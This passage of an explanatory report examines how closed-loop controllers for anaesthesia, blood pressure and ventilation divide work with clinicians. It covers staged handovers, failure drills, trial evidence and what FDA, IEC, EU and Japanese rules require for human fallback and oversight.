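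The doctors' comments suggest that timing also matters. Several wanted to form their own impression before the software pointed out unusual features, and would welcome a second look mainly when the patient failed to improve. That suits a ward round, where a doctor has time to compare her view with the machine's. If the machine suddenly fails, she may have no time to read its reasons, so any benefit would have to come from what she had already learned while it was working.

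## How should work be divided and handed back to keep clinicians engaged?

What an anaesthetist learns about the patient while a machine is working depends partly on which tasks it leaves to her. Designers can leave some decisions to her or let the division of work change during an operation. They can also have the machine warn her before it hands back control, and hospitals can have staff practise working without the machine. Most of these ideas come from aviation or from reasoning about how controllers work, and few researchers have tested them on clinicians.

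### The machine proposes and the clinician decides

A controller can calculate each dose change but wait for approval before making it. The software measures the blood pressure and displays a new pump rate, which the anaesthetist accepts, changes or rejects. She has to look at the dose whenever it changes, so she is unlikely to miss a dose that keeps rising.

In *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) call a system that needs a clinician's confirmation "semi-closed-loop". They accept that confirmation makes automation less risky, but say it can bring back the delays and workload that controllers are meant to remove. They say clinicians who adjust vasopressors by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to low blood pressure.

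If clinicians had to approve each correction, a controller that makes one a minute would need 180 approvals in a three-hour operation, and most people would soon press "accept" without reading. Approving a range would be less tiring. Suppose the pump is running at 4 millilitres per hour and the anaesthetist lets the controller go up to 6 without further approval. If the patient bleeds as in the first worked example, the rate rises by 0.4 a minute and reaches 6 after five minutes, when the controller requests permission to go higher. If she raises the limit by 2 each time, she gets three requests in the first 15 minutes, and each one gives her a reason to ask why the patient needs more.

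It is harder to decide what the pump should do if she doesn't answer. If it stays at 6 and the pressure falls by 4 mmHg a minute, the pressure would drop from 72 to 60 mmHg in three minutes. If the pump goes ahead without her, the patient is safer for the moment, but she can ignore the request as she might ignore an alarm.

In the navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris, participants lost less awareness under intermediate automation than under full automation, which supports leaving decisions to people. But the participants had only one task, and no published study appears to have compared the two arrangements in anaesthetists and measured how well the anaesthetists took over afterwards.

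Another way to divide the work is by drug. *Robotic Anesthesia* describes McSleepy, a system that can control unconsciousness, pain relief and muscle relaxation, but lets the anaesthetist control one or more of these manually. If she has difficulty ventilating the patient through a mask, she can also press a button to make the system withhold the muscle relaxant, which would be dangerous at that point because it would stop the patient breathing unaided.

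To stay aware of the patient, the anaesthetist should keep manual control of the drug whose dose is most informative about the patient's condition. For a patient who may bleed, that is probably the drug supporting the blood pressure. It is also one of the most tedious drugs to adjust, so a hospital choosing by convenience would automate it first.

Dividing closely linked drugs between an anaesthetist and an automated controller can also cause masking. If the anaesthetist gives too little painkiller, a controller that holds the EEG score on target may compensate with more propofol. The anaesthetist would then see a normal score in a patient who needed better pain relief.

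### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Decision support software can wait to show its diagnosis or dose until the clinician has examined the patient and recorded her own. If the two differ, she looks for the reason before making a final choice. She has to form a mental model of the patient to give her own answer, and she can then check the software's advice against it.

In the Imperial College simulation, intensive care doctors examined the patient and committed to a decision before seeing the AI's advice, and they rejected most of the unsafe recommendations. Because all of them worked in this order, the experiment can't show whether the order helped. Researchers could test this by showing half of the doctors the advice before they examine the patient.

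The procedure takes time, and it may lead people to reject good advice, because someone who has written down a dose may want to defend it. The same doctors also rejected some of the safe recommendations. The procedure suits only decisions that can wait a few minutes, such as those on a ward round, so nobody could use it for every correction a blood pressure controller makes.

### Which intensive care tasks would people hand over?

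*Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2024) examines how far people want to share work with machines. The researchers analysed the work of six intensive care units, drawing on observations of 30 morning shifts, and identified six core tasks. They then ran a Delphi survey of 19 data scientists, who answered the same questions over several rounds and saw the group's anonymous answers between rounds. They separately interviewed 61 clinicians (25 doctors and 36 nurses).

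The data scientists assigned each task one of four levels. At level 1, AI brings no significant benefit. At level 2, it helps, but the work always needs a person. At level 3, AI could do the task alone, but a person makes the result more reliable. At level 4, AI does the task without human input and people troubleshoot.

| Task | Level chosen | Agreement in last round | Thought AI should be used |
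|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 72.7% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 90.1% | 92% |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 90.1% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90.1% | 0% |

They therefore preferred shared work for four of the six tasks, but the highest level of automation for monitoring. In interviews, the clinicians largely agreed, although they did not vote on the levels. They wanted to make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment, and would welcome automatic monitoring if it was reliable enough to leave alone. One nurse said having to watch the current systems as well as the patient was "like a double effort".

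The agreement on monitoring was fragile. It was 63.6% in the first two rounds and passed the researchers' 70% threshold only in the third. The paper counts two experts as 18.2%, which suggests that the percentages come from 11 people rather than 19. If so, one person changing their answer produced the consensus. Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that showing people the group's answers can pressure them to conform.

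The preference is also hard to reconcile with the out-of-the-loop problem. A troubleshooter has to understand the patient at short notice, but someone who no longer does the monitoring has fewer chances to build that understanding. A doctor who still diagnoses and prescribes also relies on what she used to learn from monitoring. In intensive care, staff may have a minute or two to notice that a ventilator has stopped, so one data scientist was too optimistic in arguing that automatic monitoring might fail at times but that patients would not die from it.

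Automating the monitoring may still do less damage than automating the treatment. In the meta-analysis of 18 experiments, performance dropped most consistently after a failure when the machine had been helping to choose the action. A nurse can't watch every reading all night, so the fair comparison for automated monitoring is a nurse who is often busy elsewhere. A unit could let the machine monitor the readings while the nurse decides on each treatment and examines the patient at set times, whether or not an alarm has sounded.

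Bienefeld and colleagues resolve the conflict differently, arguing that full automation may be safer than nominal human supervision when a system is almost perfectly reliable and people can't realistically control it. They also ask how clinicians would keep the expertise to check such a system, but don't answer the question.

### Changing the division as the case changes

A fixed division of work may suit one part of an operation but not another. Under adaptive automation, the machine takes on more or less of the work as the situation changes. For example, a controller could take over the pump while the anaesthetist deals with a difficult airway, then return it to her once the patient is stable.

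Time, workload or an event in the operation could trigger the change. A more ambitious version responds to the clinician's own awareness. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) describes a possible system that would return some tasks to the operator as the operator's awareness declined. If awareness fell critically low, the system would instead take over tasks in which the operator was likely to make a mistake. It would therefore have to distinguish low awareness from critically low awareness, because the two require opposite responses.

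Smith and colleagues tested whether sensors can provide such an estimate by giving 31 volunteers a 24-minute simulated aircraft task. The volunteers tracked a target when the autopilot failed, managed fuel, monitored the aircraft's systems and answered radio calls. Six kinds of sensor recorded their brain activity, eye movements, heart, breathing and skin. The researchers stopped the task 12 times and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time, six for each of Endsley's levels. They then trained statistical models to predict the volunteers' scores from the sensor signals.

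The measure of accuracy was Q², which compares the models' errors on scores left out of the training with the errors from always guessing the average:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. For overall awareness, the main model reached 0.36. Combining models based on an EEG and an eye-tracker gave the best result, 0.48, but the typical error was still about 72% (√(1 − 0.48)) of the error from guessing the average. The researchers say that such predictions may not yet be useful for intervening in real time.

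The results would probably be worse for a clinician whose data the models had not been trained on, for two reasons. The models were always tested on people whose other results were in the training data. Each score was also an average over three consecutive trials, so neighbouring scores shared some of the same answers, and a test score could overlap with a training score. Three trials last about six minutes, so even an accurate model of this kind would be too slow to detect a brief lapse.

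With the same two sensors, the models predicted comprehension worst (0.16, compared with 0.20 for perception and 0.32 for projection). This matters because comprehension was what Endsley and Kiris's participants lost under automation. The EEG also used wet electrodes, which took a long time to apply and are sensitive to movement, and anaesthetists and nurses walk around, bend over patients and lift equipment.

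Better sensors would not solve two other problems. A machine that changes the division of work by itself creates more of the mode changes that pilots tended to miss. And if a clinician has lost track of the patient because she is overloaded, another task would make things worse. A predictable rule, such as returning control of the pump only when she asks, avoids both problems but depends on her remembering to ask.

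### Handing back control in stages

Clinicians will sometimes have to take over, however work is normally divided. Felippe and colleagues describe an early blood pressure controller that staff had to interrupt in 7 of 60 patients because the measurements failed, mostly when patients shivered. In such cases, the controller may still be able to run for a few minutes, allowing a gradual handover.

PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022), by Japan's regulator of medicines and medical devices, reviews software that controls propofol, remifentanil and a muscle relaxant. According to the report, an anaesthetist taking over from the software must recognise that automatic mode can't manage the patient, understand information such as the doses it has been giving, and switch to manual mode.

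A staged handover could support all three. Suppose the EEG sensor on a patient's forehead comes loose. The software that Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues tested at five Japanese hospitals gradually raises its target concentration of propofol when the EEG signal is poor (*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, 2023). The increase guards against the patient waking, but it doesn't mean the patient needs more of the drug.

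The following handover is hypothetical, with invented figures:

1. After the signal has been poor for a minute, a tone sounds and the screen warns that automatic control of propofol and remifentanil will end in five minutes. The pumps keep running.
2. The screen gives the reason and a short history. The propofol target was 2.6 micrograms per millilitre at the last reliable reading and is now 3.0. Remifentanil has not changed, and the patient's blood pressure has fallen from 75 to 66 mmHg.
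3. The anaesthetist looks at the patient and tries to reattach the sensor. If the signal returns, the handover stops there.
4. If it doesn't, she selects manual control. Both pumps continue from their present settings, so the doses don't jump.
5. She confirms on the screen and says aloud, "I have propofol and remifentanil." If nobody confirms within the five minutes, the system calls a second anaesthetist and keeps the pumps running at fixed settings.
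6. She lowers the propofol target to 2.6, because she knows that the software raised it as a precaution.

Without the history in step 2, she might have assumed that the patient needed a target of 3.0 and treated the low blood pressure with another drug. According to PMDA, the Japanese software already displays much of what she would need, including the operating mode, the target and estimated drug concentrations, and the doses given. It also sounds an alarm when communication fails or a measurement passes a set limit.

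In the US, the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises manufacturers on designing and testing these devices. It uses the term "exit criteria" for the information a device communicates when an automated mode is ending, such as the patient's state and the treatment delivered. It also recommends that users be able to see which mode the device is in and when it switches.

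### When to warn, and how to avoid a jump in dose

An automated system should warn the clinician while it still has ways to treat the patient. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* proposes alerting the clinician to take over when a patient does not respond to fluid as expected. An anaesthetist who gives the fluid herself notices a weak response because she expected a stronger one, and this alert would partly replace that check.

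Another trigger is a dose that has reached its limit. In one of the patients studied by Nagata and colleagues, the EEG often showed deeper anaesthesia than intended even though the software was already giving its minimum amount of propofol. The software could not reduce the dose further because the minimum was there to prevent waking.

The handover should also show how old the last measurement is. In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, a cuff measured blood pressure every 2.5 minutes, so the latest reading could be well out of date in a patient who was bleeding quickly.

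Treatment should continue unchanged when a clinician switches from automatic to manual control. Suppose a controller has raised noradrenaline to 12 millilitres per hour, but the pump still has 4 stored from the last time someone set it by hand. If selecting manual mode restored the old setting, the dose would immediately fall by two-thirds. The pump should instead start manual control at 12.

The same problem can occur on the way back to automatic control. Under the simple rule in the first worked example, each correction is 0.1 × (target − measured pressure). Suppose the software keeps calculating corrections while the anaesthetist controls the pump, and the pressure is 10 mmHg below target for ten cycles:

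stored increase = 10 × 0.1 × 10 = 10 millilitres per hour

The pump has not delivered this increase, but it would do so suddenly if automatic control resumed from the stored rate. Engineers call this build-up windup, and Felippe and colleagues list it as a hazard when a pump is at its limit or measurements drop out. The software can avoid it by starting from the rate the pump is delivering.

However, a smooth transfer can preserve a mistake. If the controller has cut the dose because a pressure sensor slipped, manual control will begin with too little of the drug. The anaesthetist needs to know why control was handed over before she trusts the controller's setting.

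Staging also can't help when a machine stops abruptly. A pump that loses power gives no five-minute warning, though a separate screen could still show the last hour's doses. There is also little evidence for staging. Felippe and colleagues report that studies often describe takeover delays without measuring them, and no published trial appears to have compared a staged handover with an abrupt one in anaesthetists.

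### Automating the switch before surgery

The drape-detection software from Ito and colleagues in Kyoto, described earlier, is meant for the planned change of mode before the first incision. They also considered triggering the change at the surgical time-out, when the team pauses to check the patient and procedure, but that comes only a minute or two before the incision, too late for extra painkiller to build up.

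The software detected the drapes in 95 of 96 recordings, with a median error of 19 seconds, and was within two minutes of the true time in about 93%. In two cases, it detected them far too early, after staff blocked the camera's view of the bed. Errors would probably be more common in practice, because the researchers used stored video from a single hospital and left out 11 recordings in which the drapes were transparent or something hid the bed.

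Ito and colleagues suggest that occasional early detection may be acceptable. But extra painkiller given before surgery starts can lower the patient's blood pressure, so the anaesthetist would still have to notice a mistaken switch.

The software has two proposed uses, which are switching the mode automatically and alerting the anaesthetist that surgery is about to start. Automatic switching would save her more work at a busy time. An alert would leave her to decide whether the patient was ready, and she could ignore a false alert without any change in treatment. Neither use would help her take over after a failure.

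### Practising for failure

Failure drills let staff practise handling faults that they rarely see with a reliable machine. In a useful drill, the trainer lets a simulated controller run long enough for the participants to turn to other work, then makes it fail without warning. The participants have to find the problem, treat the patient and explain what the machine had been doing. The trainer should vary the fault, because people who always practise with a stopped pump may not recognise a slipped sensor or an unexpected change of mode.

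If a controller failed in one operation in 1,000 (the invented figure used earlier), an anaesthetist who used it in 500 operations a year would face a failure about once every two years. Two drills a year would raise that to about five times every two years, counting the drills.

In the workshop reported in *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity*, one group discussed a problem affecting ventilators in intensive care. They considered disconnecting every patient, but recognised that this would be difficult because the patients depended on the machines. They compared the situation with Copenhagen in 1952, when medical students ventilated patients by hand. They also identified a lack of understanding of how the technology worked. Another group, discussing the care of a woman in labour whose implanted nerve stimulator might be compromised, concentrated on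 the medical care they understood and set the device aside. Because these were discussions, they show gaps in knowledge but not how quickly anyone would act.

The evidence for drills is stronger in robotic surgery, where training made teams faster at detaching the robot. Japan made training a condition of approval for closed-loop anaesthesia, but that doesn't establish how well anaesthetists take over after training. People in a simulator also expect trouble, as the anaesthetist David Gaba told colleagues in 1992. The FDA recommends that manufacturers collect data during clinical studies on how users respond to faults, which would help show how much difference that expectation makes.

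### Regular periods of manual control

Gaba was speaking at a meeting of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, where a panel discussed whether automation would harm vigilance. Edsall (1993), in *"Vigilance" Discussed by ASA Panel*, reports that Raja Parasuraman, the psychologist behind the early complacency experiments, suggested keeping people involved by giving them manual and problem-solving tasks, real or simulated, at a certain frequency. Anaesthetists have had this proposal for 34 years, although it came from a psychologist and fewer than 50 people attended the panel. Edsall mentions no test of it, and no published trial appears to have tested it in anaesthesia since.

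The idea could be applied in two ways. An anaesthetist could control the pump by hand for ten minutes in every hour, which would show her how the patient was responding. Or she could do some whole operations without the controller, which would preserve her skill but would not make her more aware of the patient during automated ones.

The right interval between manual periods is uncertain. Joel Warm, another psychologist on the panel, said that vigilance declines for about 30 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15. If that held in an operating theatre, a manual period once an hour would leave long stretches of poor vigilance. But his figures are for people watching for rare signals, and may not apply to an anaesthetist, who has other tasks as well.

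Manual periods would also cost the patient some of the benefit of the controller. According to Felippe and colleagues, trials of the more advanced blood pressure controllers found low pressure less than 2% of the time, compared with 12% to 26% under manual control. Taking 2% for the controller, ten manual minutes an hour would give:

(50 × 2% + 10 × 12%) ÷ 60 ≈ 4%

(50 × 2% + 10 × 26%) ÷ 60 = 6%

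The patient would spend two to three times as long with low blood pressure. An anaesthetist concentrating on the pump for only ten minutes might do better than this, but each period would add two changes of control. A trial would have to show that she stabilised patients faster after a failure, and by enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

Simulated tasks avoid that drawback but can be dangerous, because someone might treat a false drop in pressure shown on a real patient's monitor. Such tests should be limited to simulators, or to questions that can't affect treatment.

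Doing some work manually may not be enough to prevent deskilling. The Polish endoscopists still regularly performed colonoscopies without the software, so if the software caused their decline, this practice did not prevent it.

### Spoken updates and a named person

Team members can also keep each other up to date by talking at agreed times. The anaesthetist could say what the machine is doing and what she expects next: "Pressure is on target, but the noradrenaline has tripled in half an hour. It'll reach its limit in about eight minutes." The surgeon could then report any bleeding. In the hypothetical robotic operation described earlier, this exchange would give each of them the information the other had.

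To give the update, the anaesthetist has to look at the dose, interpret it and project it forward, which covers all three of Endsley's levels. A colleague could make it more demanding by asking her to estimate the dose before she looks. Updates interrupt work, though, and staff who hear the same reassuring sentence every half hour may stop listening. According to Edsall, Parasuraman also warned that automation can reduce communication in a team, which is a reason to schedule updates. But evidence is lacking that updates would help clinicians take over from a controller faster.

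Someone must also be responsible for watching the patient. Felippe and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide in advance who monitors the controller, when staff should take over from it, how they record the takeover and how they train for failures. Naming one person reduces the chance that the doctor and the nurse each assume the other is watching. That person needs time to examine the patient as well as the screen, and a named replacement during breaks.

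This can conflict with the reasons for buying a controller. If a hospital expects one anaesthetist to cover two theatres, she can't be in both rooms, even if she is named as the person watching both patients. Felippe and colleagues also argue that controllers could help less experienced clinicians achieve results close to an expert's. That may benefit patients while the controller works, but if it fails, those clinicians would have to manage without it, and they may have had little practice.

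## Should a clinician be the fallback at all, and what do the rules require?

Failure drills, staged handovers and periods of manual control all prepare clinicians to take over when the machine fails. But the fallback can also be a second machine or a fixed safe setting, and either might protect patients better if clinicians are slow to take over. The first argument for relying less on people is how well automated controllers do the routine work.

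### Do controllers keep patients closer to target?

The largest body of evidence concerns depth of anaesthesia. Felippe and colleagues combined 17 randomised trials, with 1,898 patients in total, that compared closed-loop control of the anaesthetic with adjustment by hand. According to Eichhorn's *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (2026), controllers kept the bispectral index within 10 points of its target for 17.6% more of the time. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* puts this at about 20 extra minutes in a two-hour operation. Patients were too deeply anaesthetised (an index below 40) for 17.2% less of the time, and they did not spend more time too lightly anaesthetised.

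Controllers have also done well with blood pressure. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled five small trials with 176 patients. The controllers kept the pressure on target for 34 percentage points more of the time than staff adjusting the drug by hand (95% confidence interval 20 to 47), and patients spent 18 percentage points less of the time with low pressure. In three of the trials, the staff were intensive care nurses, whom the researchers observed for only two to four hours. Much of the controllers' advantage may simply come from running without interruption, since a nurse with other duties can't correct the pressure every minute.

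Manual control can be poor even when clinicians follow a protocol. In the burn surgery trial described earlier, Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025) automated only the painkiller, remifentanil. Anaesthetists adjusted the propofol by hand in both groups, aiming for an index between 40 and 60. In each group, the median patient spent more than half of the time below 40.

All these results are based largely on the number the controller is designed to control, so they show that it works as designed but not that patients are better off.

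### What would patients notice?

In the 17 anaesthesia trials, patients with a controller had their breathing tubes removed 1.7 minutes sooner on average, which may matter more to hospital managers than to patients. They did not need less propofol or less of the drugs that support blood pressure. Eichhorn notes that overly deep anaesthesia may contribute to delirium and poorer thinking after surgery, so avoiding it could matter a good deal to patients.

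Joosten, Van der Linden and colleagues tested this directly by using three controllers at once during noncardiac surgery and measuring patients' thinking afterwards. Their first analysis suggested a benefit. After other doctors questioned it, they published a second analysis in *Impact of Closed-loop Anesthesia on Cognitive Function* that allowed for differences between the groups before surgery. Patients with the controllers scored 0.7 points better on a 30-point test after a week (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 1.6) and 1.1 points better after three months (0.0 to 2.2). Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers agreed that automation might have had no effect, though their data are also compatible with a modest benefit.

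The blood pressure trials are too small to provide much evidence about complications. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found no significant difference in major adverse events, but their estimate is so imprecise that the predicted risk ratio for a future trial ranges from 0 to more than 1,600. Time spent in intensive care did not differ significantly in any of the trials.

The burn trial favoured automation on its main measure, with patients in the automatic group receiving 18% less remifentanil. But Hureau and colleagues thought the reduction might be clinically irrelevant, and patients had about as much pain afterwards in either group. Among patients who had at least one episode of abnormal heart rate or blood pressure, the median share of the operation spent in that state was 4.2% under automatic control and 19.4% under manual control. However, 12 of 26 patients in the automatic group had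 such an episode, compared with 8 of 26 in the manual group. The controller seems to have shortened the episodes without making them less common.

The largest single trial had the least favourable result. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (Sinnige and colleagues, 2026) compared a self-adjusting, or closed-loop, ventilator with conventional ventilation in 1,201 intensive care patients in the Netherlands and Switzerland. In the first 28 days, patients were alive and breathing without a ventilator for a median of 16.7 days with closed-loop ventilation and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Deaths within 28 days were also similar, at 37.2% with closed-loop ventilation and 36.5% with conventional.

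Severe lack of oxygen and the need for rescue treatments, such as turning the patient face down, were less common with the closed loop, but neither difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for testing multiple outcomes. The automated group also had better ventilation by a predefined measure, but The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a critical summary of the trial, notes that only 13% of patients had enough data for it. It also notes that the comparison group received unusually careful ventilation under a strict protocol, so the closed loop might help more in a hospital with fewer or less experienced staff.

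In an older meta-analysis, *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann reviewed closed-loop control of several drugs, with a search that ended in November 2022. They called the technology a research tool with an uncertain balance of risk and benefit. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for most outcomes, according to the abstract that IVTeam reproduces. More trials have followed, but the evidence that these systems keep measurements steady is still much stronger than the evidence that they improve patients' health.

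In these trials, clinicians supervised the controllers and could take over. In the burn trial, an engineer was also present in case the software malfunctioned. The trials therefore compared a controller backed by a clinician with a clinician working alone. The results support giving the routine adjustments to a machine, but they can't show that patients would be as safe with a different fallback.

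### Tasks that are too fast for a person

A more direct argument against human fallback is that some failures leave no time for it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, gives the example of a robot that learns to perform eye surgery. The surgeon may not know exactly what the robot is sensing and may be unable to decide fast enough to correct it. The chapter argues that it may then be safer to take the person out of the loop. People would instead monitor the robot's performance continuously and review its results periodically, for individual patients and for groups.

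The chapter distinguishes devices by how much control a person has over them. Under direct control, the machine does one task and waits for the user. Under supervisory control, it works on its own, but the user can intervene when necessary. A device is autonomous if the user cannot intervene in time. A single device can have functions at different levels of control.

By this definition, a device is supervised only if its supervisor can intervene in time. In the earlier example, staff had about 60 seconds to help a critically ill patient on a ventilator. If the nearest nurse needs 90 seconds to reach the bed, the ventilator is autonomous for that patient, regardless of what its manual tells the nurse to do.

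Reviewing cases later can help future patients, but not the one already on the table. For example, a review might show that a robot cuts too deeply in very short-sighted eyes and lead the manufacturer to correct the software. A device with no human fallback therefore also needs protection that works immediately, such as a second sensor or a hard limit on how far an instrument can travel. According to the chapter, automation can also erode skills and may call for more training or more highly skilled users.

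The argument from speed is also convincing only for some machines, such as an instrument moving inside the eye or a ventilator supporting a very sick patient. It is much weaker for a noradrenaline controller during slow bleeding, when the anaesthetist has perhaps 20 minutes to act but doesn't know that she needs to.

### What the machine does not know

Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* that decision support cannot yet replace clinicians at the bedside. One reason is that the software lacks situation awareness. Another is that developers often train it on patients who differ from those it will be used on, and even small differences can change its performance considerably and expose patients to unexpected harm. They also note that few such programs have improved clinicians' performance or patients' outcomes in clinical studies. Their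 article concerns software that advises, but the first two reasons apply more strongly to a machine that acts on its own conclusions.

A controller with a fixed rule needs no training data, but it can still be used on a patient its designers did not plan for. Sinnige's trial excluded people whose finger-clip oxygen readings were unreliable, because the ventilator relies on those readings. Hureau's trial excluded people with a pacemaker or an irregular heart rhythm, because the controller estimates pain from small variations in the heartbeat. Both exclusions were sensible, but in ordinary practice someone has to recognise these patients and decide not to use the machine, or to stop using it if a patient's heart rhythm changes while it is running.

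Sensors can also mislead a controller in a patient who is otherwise suitable. According to FDA guidance on closed-loop devices, muscle relaxants, drugs that raise blood pressure and the electrical instruments surgeons use to seal vessels can all affect an EEG-based measure of unconsciousness. The guidance also notes that a clinician may base a decision on a full assessment of the patient, while the controller uses a single measurement.

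The actions of other people in the room can also change the patient's blood pressure. Suppose a surgeon clamps the aorta, the body's main artery, to repair it. The blood has fewer vessels to flow into, so the pressure above the clamp rises and the controller reduces the noradrenaline dose. Half an hour later, the surgeon releases the clamp, and the pressure drops sharply while the pump is running at its lowest rate. The controller can only respond after the drop. An anaesthetist who heard the surgeon say "clamp off in two minutes" could have given fluid and raised the dose beforehand.

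This is the best argument for a human fallback, but it depends on the clinician having information that the machine lacks. The anaesthetist who heard the surgeon had it, but the second anaesthetist in the earlier example had picked up no more about the bleeding than his controller had, even though the suction bottle was filling in the same room. Designers can also close some of the gap by giving the machine more information, as the Kyoto group did by using a camera to signal to its system that surgery was about to begin.

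### How rare, how visible and how safe?

Both cases depend on facts about failures, starting with how often they happen, which the trials can't settle. Hureau and colleagues reported no software malfunction in 26 patients, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%. Even if no ventilator had failed among the 602 patients in Sinnige's automated group, the true rate could be about 1 in 200. At that rate, a hospital that used such a ventilator on 400 patients a year would see about two failures annually.

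It also matters whether the machine can detect its own failure and then leave the patient in a safe state. The table gives simplified judgements for some failures, most of them from earlier examples.

| Failure | Can the machine detect it? | What it can do by itself | How long that protects the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG sensor comes off | Yes | Hold the propofol dose steady | Usually for several minutes |
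| Arterial pressure sensor slips | Only by comparison with another measurement | Nothing, if it has no other measurement | Not at all |
| Bleeding drives the dose to its maximum | It can detect the dose but not the cause | Hold the maximum dose and sound an alarm | Briefly, because the bleeding continues |
| Noradrenaline pump stops | Usually | Start a second pump, if one is connected | As long as the second pump runs |
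| Ventilator stops | Usually | Start a backup, if there is one | Without a backup, one to three minutes |
| Surgical robot loses its camera image | Yes | Stop moving | For a long time, unless the patient is bleeding |

Some machines can stop safely. Hureau's controller stops the remifentanil if the patient's systolic pressure falls below 80 mmHg, which is reasonable because remifentanil lowers blood pressure and wears off within minutes. But stopping noradrenaline at the same pressure could kill the patient. A designer who wants to remove the human fallback therefore has to find a safe state for each treatment, and for some treatments no safe state lasts long.

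Invented figures illustrate why detection matters. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a controller fails in 1,000 of every million operations. It detects 900 of these failures, and each time it holds the dose steady and sounds an alarm. Clinicians respond too late in 1% of these cases. The controller misses the other 100 failures, and clinicians respond too late in 40% of those.

harm = (900 × 1%) + (100 × 40%) = 9 + 40 = 49 patients

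A second machine that dealt perfectly with every detected failure would save at most 9 of these patients. If the hospital then removed the clinician, nobody would catch the undetected failures, and the number harmed could rise to 100. Better sensors would help more than a second machine. If they cut the undetected failures from 100 to 20, and clinicians remained the fallback, about 18 patients would be harmed.

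The balance is different for the ventilator because failures are easy to detect but clinicians may have only a minute to respond. They might be too late in half of the detected failures. A backup that starts by itself would then prevent most of the harm.

On these assumptions, machines are the better fallback for failures that they can detect and that leave little time to respond. A clinician is most useful when the machine fails to detect a problem. She gets no alarm in those cases, so her value as a fallback depends on having kept up with the patient all along. If she only responded to alarms, she would be doing the part of the job that a second machine could do better.

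### US guidance on closed-loop devices

FDA comes closest to asking for evidence that clinicians can take over. Its 2023 guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. For example, the device might deliver a fixed dose if a sensor becomes disconnected. If the fallback depends on the user, FDA advises manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and how long the user has before the situation becomes hazardous. It then advises them to verify that users can respond and carry out the expected tasks.

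On human factors, it recommends that manufacturers analyse how automation could lead to complacency, automation bias, loss of situation awareness and loss of skill. It also recommends that they validate that users understand how the device enters and leaves each mode, and that the measures for helping users respond to faults are effective.

Together, these recommendations resemble the time condition for recovery described earlier. However, the guidance sets no maximum takeover time and doesn't specify how long test users should supervise the system before the fault occurs. A manufacturer could therefore test alert volunteers who were waiting for an alarm, and so learn little about how an anaesthetist would respond in the third hour of a quiet operation.

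The definition of a fallback mode also excludes failures that the device does not detect. The guidance addresses some of these elsewhere. It warns of masking and recommends that the device show how much treatment it is giving and has given, with alarms if necessary, and report when it has been at its maximum for longer than expected.

Federal regulations require manufacturers to verify and validate their designs, but this guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may comply with the law in other ways.

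### The international standard

FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10 for much of the detail. This international standard for developing closed-loop controllers in medical equipment has clauses on fallback modes, alarms, usability and data recording. It also covers how a controller should respond to disturbances and how designers should specify its performance, such as how far the measurement overshoots the target.

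Manufacturers can use the standard or an equivalent method. The standard provides a structure for identifying hazards and documenting how the device addresses them. FDA does not cite any maximum takeover time from the standard, and it presents the advice to verify that users can respond as its own recommendation.

### US guidance on decision support

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) addresses whether software that advises clinicians counts as a medical device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, explains that FDA revised this guidance on 6 January to clarify how it interprets four criteria in a 2016 law. Software that meets all four is exempt from regulation as a device. Software that analyses medical images or signals from a monitoring device does not meet one of the criteria, so a program that predicts low blood pressure from the arterial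 waveform would not be exempt. Another criterion requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The 2022 version excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. FDA has now removed most of that language, according to an analysis in the National Law Review, though at least one passage still contradicts the change, possibly by oversight. *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that FDA moved its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions to the criterion about independent review. That placement makes sense because a doctor with 30 seconds to act can't examine a list of reasons, however good they are.

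The guidance doesn't call for proof that a clinician can take over or reject bad advice in time. Time pressure affects only whether FDA regulates the software, and FDA doesn't review how doctors respond to mistakes made by exempt software.

### The European Union and Japan

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include AI in many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The stop control must halt the system in a safe state. A plain off switch on a noradrenaline controller would not meet that condition, because stopping the drug is itself dangerous.

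The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

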